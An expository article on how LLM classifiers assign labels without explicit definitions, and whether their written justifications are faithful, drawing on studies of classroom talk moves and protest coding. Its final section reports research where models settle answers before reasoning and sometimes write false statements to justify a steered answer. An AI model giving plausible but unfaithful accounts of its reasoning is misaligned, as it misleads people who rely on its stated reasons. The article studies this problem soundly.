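# Explaining the labels of LLM classifiers that are given no explicit theory

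## LLM classifiers and what it means to explain a label

An LLM classifier is a large language model (LLM) that someone has prompted to assign a text to one of a set of categories. The LLM itself is a general-purpose neural network trained to continue text. Classification is much older than LLMs, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) counts sorting mail and grading homework among its examples. Earlier systems usually had to learn each category from many hand-labelled examples, but an LLM can start from a written request, so it takes less work to set up. Researchers now use LLM classifiers on classroom talk, exam questions and reports of political events.

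When asked, the model also gives a reason for its label. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), for example, LLMs labelled utterances from 63 mathematics lessons and gave their reasoning along with each label. Such reasons tend to read well, and a teacher who receives one will naturally take it as an account of how the model arrived at the label. It is such an account only if it matches what happened between the prompt and the label.

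### From prompt to label

The prompt is a single piece of text containing the instructions, the category names and the text to classify. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025) includes a complete prompt. It tells the model to act as an expert analyst of educational discourse, lists six allowed labels with a one-line definition of each, names the kinds of remark to leave unlabelled, and requires the answer in a fixed machine-readable format. Classroom dialogue follows in chunks of 30 lines.

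The model splits all this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Slides from Vassar College (2025) show the trick that turns this into classification: the prompt ends with "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and the probability of "positive" as the next word does the work of a classifier's score. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For a label of several tokens the probabilities multiply, since, as course notes from Calvin University set out, a language model of this type factors the probability of a string into next-token predictions:

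P(label | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose a student in a mathematics lesson has written 7 on the board, and the teacher asks, "Why did you write seven?" An LLM classifier must label the question "pressing for reasoning", "pressing for accuracy" or "none". For the first word, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "pressing" and 0.4 to "none". After "pressing for", it assigns 0.6 to "reasoning" and 0.4 to "accuracy". The whole labels then have probabilities of 0.36 for "pressing for reasoning", 0.24 for "pressing for accuracy" and 0.40 for "none". A program that takes the most likely token at each step will output "pressing for reasoning", although "none" is the most likely label. A program that samples each token in proportion to its probability may output any of the three labels, and a different one on the next run. Part of the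 explanation for a label can therefore be the wording of the category names or a setting of the program, rather than anything about teaching.

When a model labels a whole chunk of dialogue in one reply, as in Vanacore and Kizilcec's set-up, it predicts each label partly from the labels it has already written. Prompts also differ in whether they ask for the reason before or after the label, and this order affects what the reason can record.

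### A classifier whose weights are its explanation

Logistic regression on word counts, an older method, shows what a complete explanation would look like. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst work through a spam filter that counts the word "nigerian" (weight −1.0), the word "prince" (−1.0) and the phrase "nigerian prince" (4.0) in an email. The filter multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z). An email that contains the phrase once scores −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, which gives a probability of spam of about 0.88. An email with "prince" alone scores −1, which gives a probability of about 0.27.

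Nothing else affects the decision, so anyone with the three weights and a calculator can reproduce every label the filter gives, see how much each word added, and predict the effect of deleting one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this property simulatability, meaning that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time.

Even here the weights need careful reading, because each depends on which other features the model includes. "Prince" has a negative weight although it belongs to the phrase that identifies the spam, because the phrase's own weight already counts toward the spam label. Lipton gives a similar medical example, in which the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A large enough model also stops being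 simulatable, since nobody can hold fifty thousand word weights in mind at once.

An LLM has billions of weights, and hardly any of them corresponds to a word or idea that a person could name. Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues (2021), in *Using Transformers to Provide Teachers with Personalized Feedback on their Classroom Discourse*, used the kind of classifier that preceded LLMs in education. They trained smaller language models on sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. Given a teacher sentence and the student sentence just before it, the model outputs a probability for each of six kinds of talk and for "none". Its weights are as unreadable as an LLM's, but we know that it learned its categories from the annotators' decisions. An LLM classifier doesn't get that training, so the meaning of its categories has to come from the prompt or from associations the model formed earlier,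 on other text.

### What a theory adds to the bare names

A construct is the abstract property that a category is meant to capture. For example, "pressing a student for reasoning" is a construct that no particular word or grammatical form defines. A codebook is a document that defines constructs for the people who apply them, with rules on what to include and exclude, and examples.

The two "pressing" labels in the invented case come from a real codebook, which is based on a theory of classroom discussion called accountable talk. *The TalkMoves Dataset* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) defines pressing for reasoning as prompting students to explain, give evidence, share the thinking behind a decision, or connect ideas or representations. It defines pressing for accuracy as prompting them to make a mathematical contribution or use mathematical language. The theory gives a reason to separate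 the two, because it groups talk moves by what they hold students accountable to: the learning community, content knowledge, or rigorous thinking. Pressing for accuracy serves content knowledge, and pressing for reasoning serves rigorous thinking. A teacher whose questions nearly all press for accuracy can therefore see from the count that few of them ask for rigorous thinking.

The label for "Why did you write seven?" depends on the surrounding talk, read with the purpose of the distinction in mind. If the teacher wants the thinking that led to 7, the question is pressing for reasoning. If the student has misread a figure and the teacher wants the right one, a coder could defend labelling it pressing for accuracy. If the student wrote the 7 where the date should go, the question is classroom administration, which the model should leave unlabelled under Vanacore and Kizilcec's prompt.

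The names alone leave a good deal open, as a comparison of several guides to classroom talk makes plain. They agree about the core of the construct. TERC's *Teachers’ Facilitation of Classroom Science Discussions*, a coding scheme for science lessons, likewise has press-for-reasoning moves, which push students to dig into their reasoning and provide evidence. At the edges the guides part ways:

- The TalkMoves codebook, as Vanacore and Kizilcec reproduce it, files "How did you solve it?" and "How can you figure that out?" under accuracy, and "How did you know?" under reasoning. A guide for teachers from Grand Valley State University offers "How did you figure that out?" as a way to dig into a student's thinking.
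- EdTrust's *Discussion Moves AT Sourcebook* (2014) illustrates pressing for accuracy with "Where can we find that?", a request for a source. In the TalkMoves codebook the typical request is for an answer, such as "What is 6 times 6?"

Neither an intelligent reader nor a model could work out these conventions from the two names alone. The remedy is theoretical grounding, which means giving the model an explicit account of what the categories mean, how to recognise them and why the distinction exists. When that account comes from a view of teaching and learning, it is called pedagogical grounding. Prompts vary in how much grounding they provide. Vanacore and Kizilcec's shortest prompt includes definitions and exclusions but omits the three purposes. Many prompts include less, and some give only the category names, though a model will still produce a label from these.

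### Three questions inside one "why"

A teacher who asks why the classifier chose "pressing for reasoning" could be asking any of three things.

One way to explain a single label on a single text is to identify what in the text led the model to assign it. It may have been the word "why", the word "you", or something the student said two lines earlier.

A classifier's implicit criterion is the rule its labels in fact follow, whether or not anyone has stated it. The rule also covers texts that nobody has tried yet. For example, it might be "label every question that begins with 'why' as pressing for reasoning". Knowing what influenced the model's labels is not enough to identify the rule. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heat maps for an image classifier, one marking the evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky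 and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them.

*Is that rule the right one for the construct?* A rule can be fully known and accurate but still wrong for its purpose. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk.

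Classroom talk has a milder version of this. In Vanacore and Kizilcec's test, Claude 4.5 Opus, a leading model of late 2025, was given definitions but no examples. It found 96% of the utterances that experts had labelled as pressing for reasoning, but the experts had given that label to only 20% of the utterances it picked out. Pressing for reasoning is rare, making up 1.17% of teacher sentences in the TalkMoves dataset, so at that rate a classifier with those two scores would still be right about 95% of the time on whether a sentence presses for reasoning. Even so, the model's implicit criterion is much broader than the codebook's. How serious this is depends partly on whose definition is used. Counting "How did you solve it?" as pressing for reasoning does not follow the TalkMoves convention, but it is close to Grand Valley's.

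We can answer the first two questions about the spam filter together by looking at its weights. For an LLM, the questions need separate answers, and the available kinds of explanation address different ones.

| Kind of explanation | What it consists of | What it tries to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for how much each part of the text contributed to the label | What moved the model |
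| Extractive rationale | Words or sentences from the text, offered as the evidence | What moved the model |
| Counterfactual | A changed version of the text, to see whether the label changes | What moved the model; with many changed versions, what rule it follows |
| Reading of internal activations | Measurements inside the network while it processes the text | What moved the model, and sometimes what rule it follows |
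| Readable substitute | A simpler model that imitates the classifier's labels | What rule the model follows |
| Self-explanation | The model's own free-text reasons | What moved the model, often in the wording of a rule or a definition |
| Comparison with a codebook or expert labels | A check of the labels, or of a stated rule, against the construct | Whether the rule is right |

Only the last row directly addresses whether the rule is right, and it explains nothing about the model. Self-explanations cause the most confusion because a single sentence can seem to give evidence, a rule and a justification, as in "The teacher asks the student to justify an answer, which is pressing for reasoning."

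### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers were debating what counts as an explanation well before LLM classifiers. In 2016, Lipton criticized papers for praising models as "interpretable" without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which convey something useful about a decision without necessarily revealing the mechanism. He warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy people may end up with ones that are plausible but misleading. In 2018, Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She disputed that readable models must be less accurate, mainly for structured data with meaningful features, and lesson transcripts are not that kind of data. The terminology never fully settled. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025),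 in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, presented Lipton's scheme with "explainability" as the umbrella term, then added footnotes after publication to say that Lipton's own umbrella term is "interpretability".

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard treatment of the two terms that matter most for LLM classifiers, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which researchers often measure by how well the explanation matches the reasons people would give. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's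 actual reasoning.

A correct label does not show that the explanation is plausible or faithful, because correctness depends only on whether the label fits the codebook. Suppose the classifier labels "Why did you write seven?" as pressing for reasoning, the experts agree, and the model adds that the teacher wants the student to justify the answer. If the word "why" alone produced the label, that explanation is plausible but unfaithful. For the same correct label, the explanation "because the sentence starts with 'why'" would have been faithful, but most teachers would have thought it a poor reason. Faithful explanations are at least as important for wrong labels, since someone has to find out what went wrong.

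For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg rule out three tests of faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Comparing explanations with expert labels fails because it depends on what the model *should* have done. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations than without them is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to how the model decided.

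An explanation can still be tested against the model's behaviour, for example by deleting the words it names and seeing whether the label changes. Such tests rest on their own assumptions, and a modest sample of labels may fit more than one explanation. If every "why" question in a lesson presses for reasoning, and no other question does, a classifier that looks only for the word "why" will produce the same labels as one that tracks the teacher's purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They propose asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to the automated scoring of teaching, where the people affected must be able to understand a score and contest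 it. A teacher who relies on an unfaithful explanation to contest a label is disputing reasons that played no part in it.

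## What decides the label when no definition is given

An LLM classifier will label a text even if no one has explained the categories, so a researcher can finish a large labelling job without deciding what the categories mean. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) examines this problem in political science. Its running example is a researcher who suspects that large, peaceful protests encourage other people to oppose a government, and who needs to find the articles in a news archive that report a protest. The easiest way is to send every article to a model with the prompt "Classify as protest: yes/no". The labels will look sensible, but whether a riot, a strike or one person with a placard counts will depend on what the model associates with the word "protest".

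### From a word to a category

Halterman and Keith take their terms from Robert Adcock and David Collier, who in 2001 described how political scientists turn ideas into measurements. A background concept is the broad cluster of meanings people attach to a word such as "protest". A systematized concept is the specific version a researcher adopts for one study and writes down in a codebook. Conceptualization is the process of turning the first into the second.

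Prompts differ in how much of a label's meaning they specify. Some give only the label, as in "Is this a protest?", and rely on its meaning being obvious or on the model having learned it in training. A dictionary definition adds a general sense. WordNet, a lexical database, defines a protest as "a public (often organized) manifestation of dissent", which is true of most protests but doesn't settle how many people it takes or whether it still counts if they break windows. A stipulative definition settles such points for a particular purpose. ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by three or more people who do not use violence themselves, though others may use it against them.

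Stipulations can be impossible to guess. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document collection with sixteen categories, compares prompts at all three levels. In its stipulative prompt, "budget" covers check stubs and requests for campaign contributions. The TalkMoves convention that "How did you solve it?" counts as pressing for accuracy is the same kind of stipulation.

Halterman and Keith compared four codebook definitions of protest that political scientists use. They come from ACLED, the Automated Content Extraction program (ACE), the CAMEO scheme behind several machine-coded event datasets, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which covers the United States. The definitions run from about 40 words to more than 700, and they disagree on ordinary cases.

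| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person protesting | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs three or more | Yes, by implication | Yes, no minimum size |
| Violence by the protesters | Yes, includes riots | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Labour strike | Yes | Only with a demonstration | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
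| Demonstration in favour of a policy | Not mentioned | No | No, coded as diplomatic cooperation | Coded separately, as a rally |

One test sentence in Halterman and Keith's paper is "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses". A coder who follows ACLED has to leave it out, while a coder who follows CAMEO can label it violent protest. Halterman and Keith stress that none of the codebooks they compare is more accurate than the others, because each serves a different kind of study. A model given only the word "protest" also applies some version of the concept, but nobody has chosen which one.

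### Silent failure

A wrong label can come from a conceptualization error or a scoring error. In a conceptualization error, the codebook omits something that matters, so even an expert who applies it perfectly mislabels some texts. In a scoring error, the codebook is complete but the coder misapplies it. If a researcher wants to include only peaceful protests and the codebook doesn't mention violence, labeling a riot as a protest results from a conceptualization error. If the codebook excludes violence, the same label results from a scoring error.

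This division assumes that a complete codebook gives every text one correct label, and Halterman and Keith set aside subjective tasks and truly ambiguous texts for that reason. Real constructs often don't fit this assumption. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled texts from 14 political science studies, using shared codebooks they had reconstructed from the published articles. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. They had no training or discussion beforehand, so a practised team would probably agree more. A clearer codebook for one of the studies also raised their agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Even so, some disagreement may remain however clear the definition is.

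Before LLMs, conceptualization errors tended to surface early because human coders asked questions. When labelling articles about protests, for example, they might ask whether labour strikes count or how many people must be present. The researcher had to answer, and the answers went into the codebook. An LLM given only the word "protest" returns a plausible label for an article about a strike without asking whether strikes count. Halterman and Keith call this "silent failure". The usual prompt makes it more likely because the model must reply with one of the allowed labels and so can't ask a question.

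*What is a protest anyway?* gives examples of researchers who left labels undefined. Brandt and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs a document and a list of event labels with no definitions, and Ziems and colleagues (2024) mostly left definitions out of their prompts for 25 social science benchmarks. Its 2025 preprint includes a case from Halterman's own earlier work on communal violence in India, in which the researchers had a language model check articles against "Did police fail to act or not intervene?" without defining intervention.

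Running several models can partly substitute for the missing questions. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 LLMs label the same texts and measured how divided the models were on each one with the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes. The score is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies where the human coders were more reliable, the score averaged 0.075 on texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 on texts that divided them. A researcher can therefore use disagreement between models to find the texts that need a rule. But these models all had a codebook. Models given only a word may all apply the same everyday meaning and agree on a label that the researcher never intended.

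### Why a more accurate model does not help

Suppose that 10% of the texts in an archive report a peaceful protest and another 5% report violent events. The researcher wants to count only peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence. An annotator who applies this codebook perfectly will report 15%. A model that makes scoring errors might report 18%. A better model will come closer to 15%, which is still 50% higher than the correct figure of 10%.

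Statistical correction runs into the same obstacle. Halterman and Keith recommend a method called prediction-powered inference, in which experts label a random sample by hand and the researcher uses the sample to estimate how far off the model is:

corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

The corrected estimate reflects the experts' concept in every case. If the experts use the incomplete codebook, the corrected share is 18 − (18 − 15) = 15%, because the method removes the model's scoring errors but not the conceptualization error. If the experts use a complete codebook, the corrected share is 18 − (18 − 10) = 10%, which is right even though the model never received the definition. If the model has the complete codebook but the experts have the incomplete one, the correction changes a correct estimate of 10% to 15%.

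Halterman and Keith advise against prompting with the bare word and relying on experts who know what they mean by it, because a definition that exists only in someone's head gives other experts nothing to check or repeat. The correction also fixes only the total. Each riot that the model labelled as a protest keeps its label, along with any reason the model gave for it. That may not matter to a political scientist who needs one percentage, but it doesn't help a teacher asking about one question in one lesson.

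Halterman and Keith extend the argument from counting protests to estimating their effects, using a simulation. It involves no texts and no LLM. They generated artificial events with an outcome that follows a known equation:

outcome = β₀ + 1 × (peaceful protest) − 5 × (violent event) + β₂ × (another factor) + random noise

The true effect of peaceful protest is therefore 1, and that of violence is −5. Only peaceful protests get the label "protest" under the complete codebook, but violent events also get it under the incomplete one. Each run has 1,000 simulated expert labels that follow the codebook exactly and 10,000 simulated LLM labels that follow it with random errors, at rates from 20% down to zero. A correction method similar to the one above then combines the two sets to estimate the effect of protest.

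Over 250 runs, the estimates under the complete codebook centred on the true effect and became more precise as the error rate fell. Under the incomplete codebook, they were biased at every error rate, including zero. Such a bias can even reverse the sign of the effect. If 10% of the texts in the earlier archive report events with an effect of 1 and 5% report events with an effect of −5, the average effect of everything labelled "protest" is (10 × 1 + 5 × (−5)) / 15 = −1. The researcher would conclude that protest has a negative effect, even though the effect of peaceful protest is positive.

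Because these results follow from how Halterman and Keith built the simulation, they prove that the bias exists whenever a codebook omits something that affects the outcome. The simulation doesn't measure how often real codebooks omit such things, or how an actual LLM would treat a riot.

### Different rules, nearly the same labels

Comparing a model's labels with those of experts who have a good codebook gives only limited evidence of whether the model has the right concept. Suppose there are two rules for deciding which of 1,000 hypothetical teacher questions press for reasoning. The keyword rule picks every question that starts with "why", while the theory-based rule picks every question that asks students to explain or justify their thinking.

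| | Asks for the student's thinking | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "why" | 60 | 20 |
| Does not start with "why" | 40 | 880 |

The rules agree on 60 + 880 = 940 questions. They differ on 20 questions like "Why is the door open?" and 40 like "How did you know it was a right angle?" A model that follows the keyword rule therefore scores 94% against experts who apply the theory, and a reader who sees only this score may well conclude the model understands the theory.

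The model can also justify all 940 correct labels in the theory's words. For the 60, it can write that the teacher wants the student to explain the thinking behind an answer, and for the 880, that the teacher is asking for a fact or managing the class. Each statement is true of its question, so a teacher who checks it against the transcript will find nothing wrong, even though it is not faithful to how the model chose the label.

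Reading more examples reveals the difference between the rules only slowly. Someone who checks 20 questions at random has about a 29% chance of seeing none of the 60 on which the rules differ. Consistent labels don't show which rule produced them either, because a keyword rule also gives the same answer every time. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting keywords is easy to replicate but usually misses part of the concept.

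The rarity of the label inflates the score here too, since a classifier that never assigned it would reach 90%. The keyword model picks 80 questions, including 60 of the 100 that press for reasoning. The most informative test uses only the 60 disputed questions, all of which the keyword model gets wrong. However, choosing them requires someone to suspect the keyword rule already, and there may be other rules that nobody has thought of. The same caution applies when the prompt does contain a codebook. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) makes the point, for political events, that good performance under one prompt does not establish that a model follows the coding rules.

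### What the model uses instead

When a label has no definition, the everyday meaning of its name seems to decide much of how it is applied. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the classifier or scoring method in each of 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed answer and needs no training on the task. Jev did as well as the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, mostly ones where the label names were enough to apply the labels. It did worse on the other 34, and for 18 of these Šuppa and Kopčan traced the shortfall mainly to a convention not stated in the label name.

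In one dataset of hateful posts, the annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the name's literal meaning and assigned the label to 85 posts, where the annotators had assigned it to 150. Models from three other vendors also fell short on every test set of this kind that Šuppa and Kopčan gave them, so checking with another model may not reveal a missing convention. The diagnosis involves some judgement, since an LLM drafted the causes and one author checked them. Adding sentences that state the conventions raised scores by only 2.5 points on average, so unstated conventions are probably not the only cause.

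Label names can affect a model's answers even when the prompt includes labelled examples or definitions. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit online promotion, found that with more than two categories, meaningful names worked better than abstract symbols even when the prompt included labelled examples. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), replacing option names with neutral letters changed over half of one model's answers, although the definitions stayed the same. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried more specific label names for classifying Reddit users' responses to misinformation and found that how much they helped, if at all, varied by topic.

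#### Keywords

A label's name is also associated with certain words. An article that mentions marchers, placards and riot police is probably about a protest, and a model could do well by looking for such words. How much current models depend on them is less clear than the example of the 1,000 questions might suggest. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some evidence that models don't rely on keywords alone. It used short clinical descriptions of emotional situations, written without emotion words, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. These classifiers could tell the emotions apart, scoring between 0.93 and 0.99 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

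The models had therefore extracted more from the texts than any list of emotion words could supply. But a model may have that information and still base its label on a keyword when one is present. In most real texts, as in 60 of the invented questions, the keyword and the construct appear together, so we can't tell from the label alone which of them affected it.

#### The order and frequency of labels

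Some influences on the label have nothing to do with its meaning. Researchers found that earlier LLMs could favour an answer because its token is common in general or because of its place in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this with multiple-choice questions about teaching, moving the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn. Some models tended to avoid option D, but the test could not separate the effect of the letter from that of the last position.

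Zhao and colleagues proposed an influential remedy, contextual calibration, in 2021. It measures the model's label probabilities on an input with no content, such as "N/A", and divides the probabilities for real inputs by them. Suppose a model gives "accuracy" a probability of 0.6 and "reasoning" 0.4 on "N/A", and gives them 0.55 and 0.45 on a real question. Dividing gives 0.55 / 0.6 = 0.92 for "accuracy" and 0.45 / 0.4 = 1.13 for "reasoning", so the label changes from "accuracy" to "reasoning". The question had moved the model toward "reasoning", but not far enough to overcome its starting preference for "accuracy".

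A longer name is also at a disadvantage when a program compares the probabilities of whole labels, because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) corrected for both length and starting preference, and raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 30.6 to 46.7 across eight datasets. The original form of contextual calibration instead lowered the score to 5.7.

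These effects are weaker in newer models but still present. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten leading LLMs rate sentences from film reviews from 1 to 5, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant very positive instead of very negative. When they translated the numbers back into words, between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings had changed. Contextual calibration did not reduce the problem in their follow-up tests on smaller models. With one of these models, Qwen3-8B, cutting the instructions to a minimum raised the share of changed labels by 48.8 points but lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points, so an accuracy score would hardly have revealed the inconsistency.

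Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They moved the correct answer to exam questions between positions A and D and compared accuracy at the best and worst positions. With no examples in the prompt, the gap was 15.3 points for a very small model and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to reason step by step reduced its gap from 8.1 to 1.5 points, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

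The two studies measure different things, which accounts for some of the contrast. Accuracy can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and a film review is more likely than an exam question to fall between two answers. Wang and colleagues also turned reasoning off, as people often do to save money when labeling thousands of texts. For most models in Nakamura and colleagues' study, small changes to the prompt altered labels mainly on texts that the human coders disagreed about. So the order of the options is unlikely to explain the label on a clear case, but it might be the whole explanation on a borderline one. Running the prompt again with the options reversed is an easy way to check.

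### The case for relying on the model's own understanding

Some researchers don't see the missing definition as a serious problem. Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) argue in *GPT as a measurement tool* that current models understand most concepts well enough to measure them from a short description. They present GABRIEL, a software package that sends texts to a GPT model and returns labels or ratings from 0 to 100. OpenAI, which makes GPT, hosts the paper. Asirvatham lists OpenAI as an affiliation, and Mokski did the work while employed there.

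To test accuracy, they collected more than 300 human-labelled datasets and turned them into over 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an article is about sport or a speech opposes immigration. The best models reached a median accuracy of 85%. They also compared how closely GPT-5 and individual human raters matched the human consensus on 23 qualities, including politeness and aspects of democracy. GPT-5 came closer than the individual raters on 13, was further away on 3 and did about the same on 7.

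Nakamura and colleagues, who have no stated tie to OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion with models from six developers. On the more reliable half of their studies, every model except the oldest agreed with the human coders at between 0.47 and 0.64, while the humans agreed with one another at 0.61. But the models worked from full codebooks, so the result supports the claim that LLMs apply instructions about as well as people do. It is compatible with Halterman and Keith's worry that the instructions are missing something.

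The median in the broader test also obscures the weakest results. Accuracy at the tenth percentile was only around 50% or a little above, so on roughly one task in ten even the best models did little better than a coin toss, or worse. Someone who starts a new task with a bare label can't know in advance whether it will be one of those tasks.

A label can be accurate for the wrong reason, so Asirvatham and colleagues test for "directness", meaning that the measurement comes from the relevant content of the text. Accuracy was no lower on datasets released after a model's training data ended, which is evidence against the models having memorized the published labels. To test whether a model guesses a speaker's view on one subject from the speaker's general politics, they generated 1,000 speeches by imaginary Labour politicians, with and without a passage supporting environmental protection.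 Removing the passage cut the average "pro environment" rating from 93.5 to 2.2, while the "left wing" rating fell only from 97.1 to 93.8. In a harder test on real reports about local business regulation, deleting the environmental content lowered the rating for strict environmental rules by 81%. They attributed much of the remaining rating to environmental material that the deletion had missed.

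This is good evidence that GPT was not inferring environmental views from party politics. It doesn't rule out the keyword rule, because deleting everything about the environment also deletes every environmental keyword. A model that only looked for "climate" and "emissions" would have passed too. Removing from a lesson all the questions that press for reasoning would likewise remove most of those that start with "why", so a keyword classifier's count would fall just as the theory predicts.

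Asirvatham and colleagues also had GPT write 100 differently worded definitions for each of ten qualities, used them to rate passages from State of the Union addresses, and compared the ratings with those GPT gave when given only the name. The average correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for nine of the qualities, and 0.64 for the tenth, "anger towards other party". They conclude that a definition is not always necessary, which seems right for a quality such as "religious rhetoric", where a researcher may want just the ordinary meaning. But GPT wrote the definitions, and all the definitions of a quality were meant to express the same core concept. The high correlations show that GPT's interpretation of a name is stable, not that it matches what a particular researcher has in mind.

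One test used 3,000 invented posts about clean energy, landscapes or wildlife. When the prompt included a definition that restricted "pro environment" to clean energy, the model rated the wildlife posts 6 on average. When the prompt gave only the name, it rated the same posts 85. Each rating fits a reasonable reading of the phrase, so a researcher who had clean energy in mind but typed only the name would have received the 85s with no sign that anything was missing.

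## How the written justification is produced

A researcher who wants to know how a model interpreted "pro environment" can ask it to explain its ratings. The model generates this explanation token by token, the same way it generates the label. What the explanation can reveal depends partly on whether the model writes it before or after the label.

### Label first or reasoning first

In label-first prompting, the model reads its input x (the instructions and the text to classify) and writes a label y. It then writes an explanation e, with both x and y now part of its input. If "~" means "is drawn from", the two steps are:

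y ~ p(y | x), then e ~ p(e | x, y)

The model writes the label before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the label. The explanation may still be accurate, because the model can draw on the same internal calculations that led to the label, but the procedure does not require this. Because a model's next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, the model will explain a label that a person typed in just as it would if it had chosen that label itself.

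For *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) needed worked examples with explanations, and they built these from cases that a model had labelled wrongly. They gave the model the correct label for each case and had it write a step-by-step explanation of that label rather than the one it had chosen.

In reasoning-first prompting, the model writes its reasoning r, often called a chain of thought, and then the label:

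r ~ p(r | x), then y ~ p(y | x, r)

When a model writes its reasoning before choosing a label, the reasoning can affect the label. Suppose that, for "Why did you write seven?", a model writes about the student's thinking in 70% of runs and about checking the number in the other 30%. It chooses "pressing for reasoning" with probability 0.95 after the first kind of reasoning and 0.10 after the second. The overall probability of that label is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695, but the probability in any one run depends heavily on which reasoning the model wrote. If the probability were 0.695 after either kind, the reasoning would make no difference to the label.

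Reasoning that influences the label can still omit a cue that mattered. The word "why" may cause the model to write about the student's thinking so often, yet the reasoning need not mention that word. The label also depends directly on x, so a cue in x can affect the label without going through the reasoning.

The model may have settled on an answer before it starts to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that simple classifiers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward a different answer changed the answer, and the model sometimes wrote false statements to support the new one. How early the answer forms probably varies by task. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) points to evidence that in multi-step arithmetic the answer tends to form as the model writes.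 A model can label a classroom question without writing any reasoning, so it seems more likely to settle on a label early.

The order of fields in the output format can determine whether the label or the reasoning comes first. A prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) specifies a record with an "answer" field followed by an "explanation" field, which makes it label-first. Swapping the fields would make it reasoning-first. Reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before they reply, first write the reasoning r, then a reply containing the label and a short explanation e. The explanation a teacher reads is then separate from the reasoning and may omit parts of it.

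### Why a convincing justification is easy to write

LLMs learn from many texts in which people give reasons for labels, such as marked essays, coding manuals and advice for teachers. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model can reproduce the typical phrasing and structure of explanations without understanding what an explanation is. The phrasing and structure are enough to make a justification read well, whether or not the model has that understanding.

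Some training data consists of reasons written to fit a known answer. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes models that learn from explanations of diagnoses, each produced by a generator that had both the patient's record and the correct diagnosis. Such examples teach a model what a good reason for a given label looks like, but they contain no information about what leads the model itself to a label.

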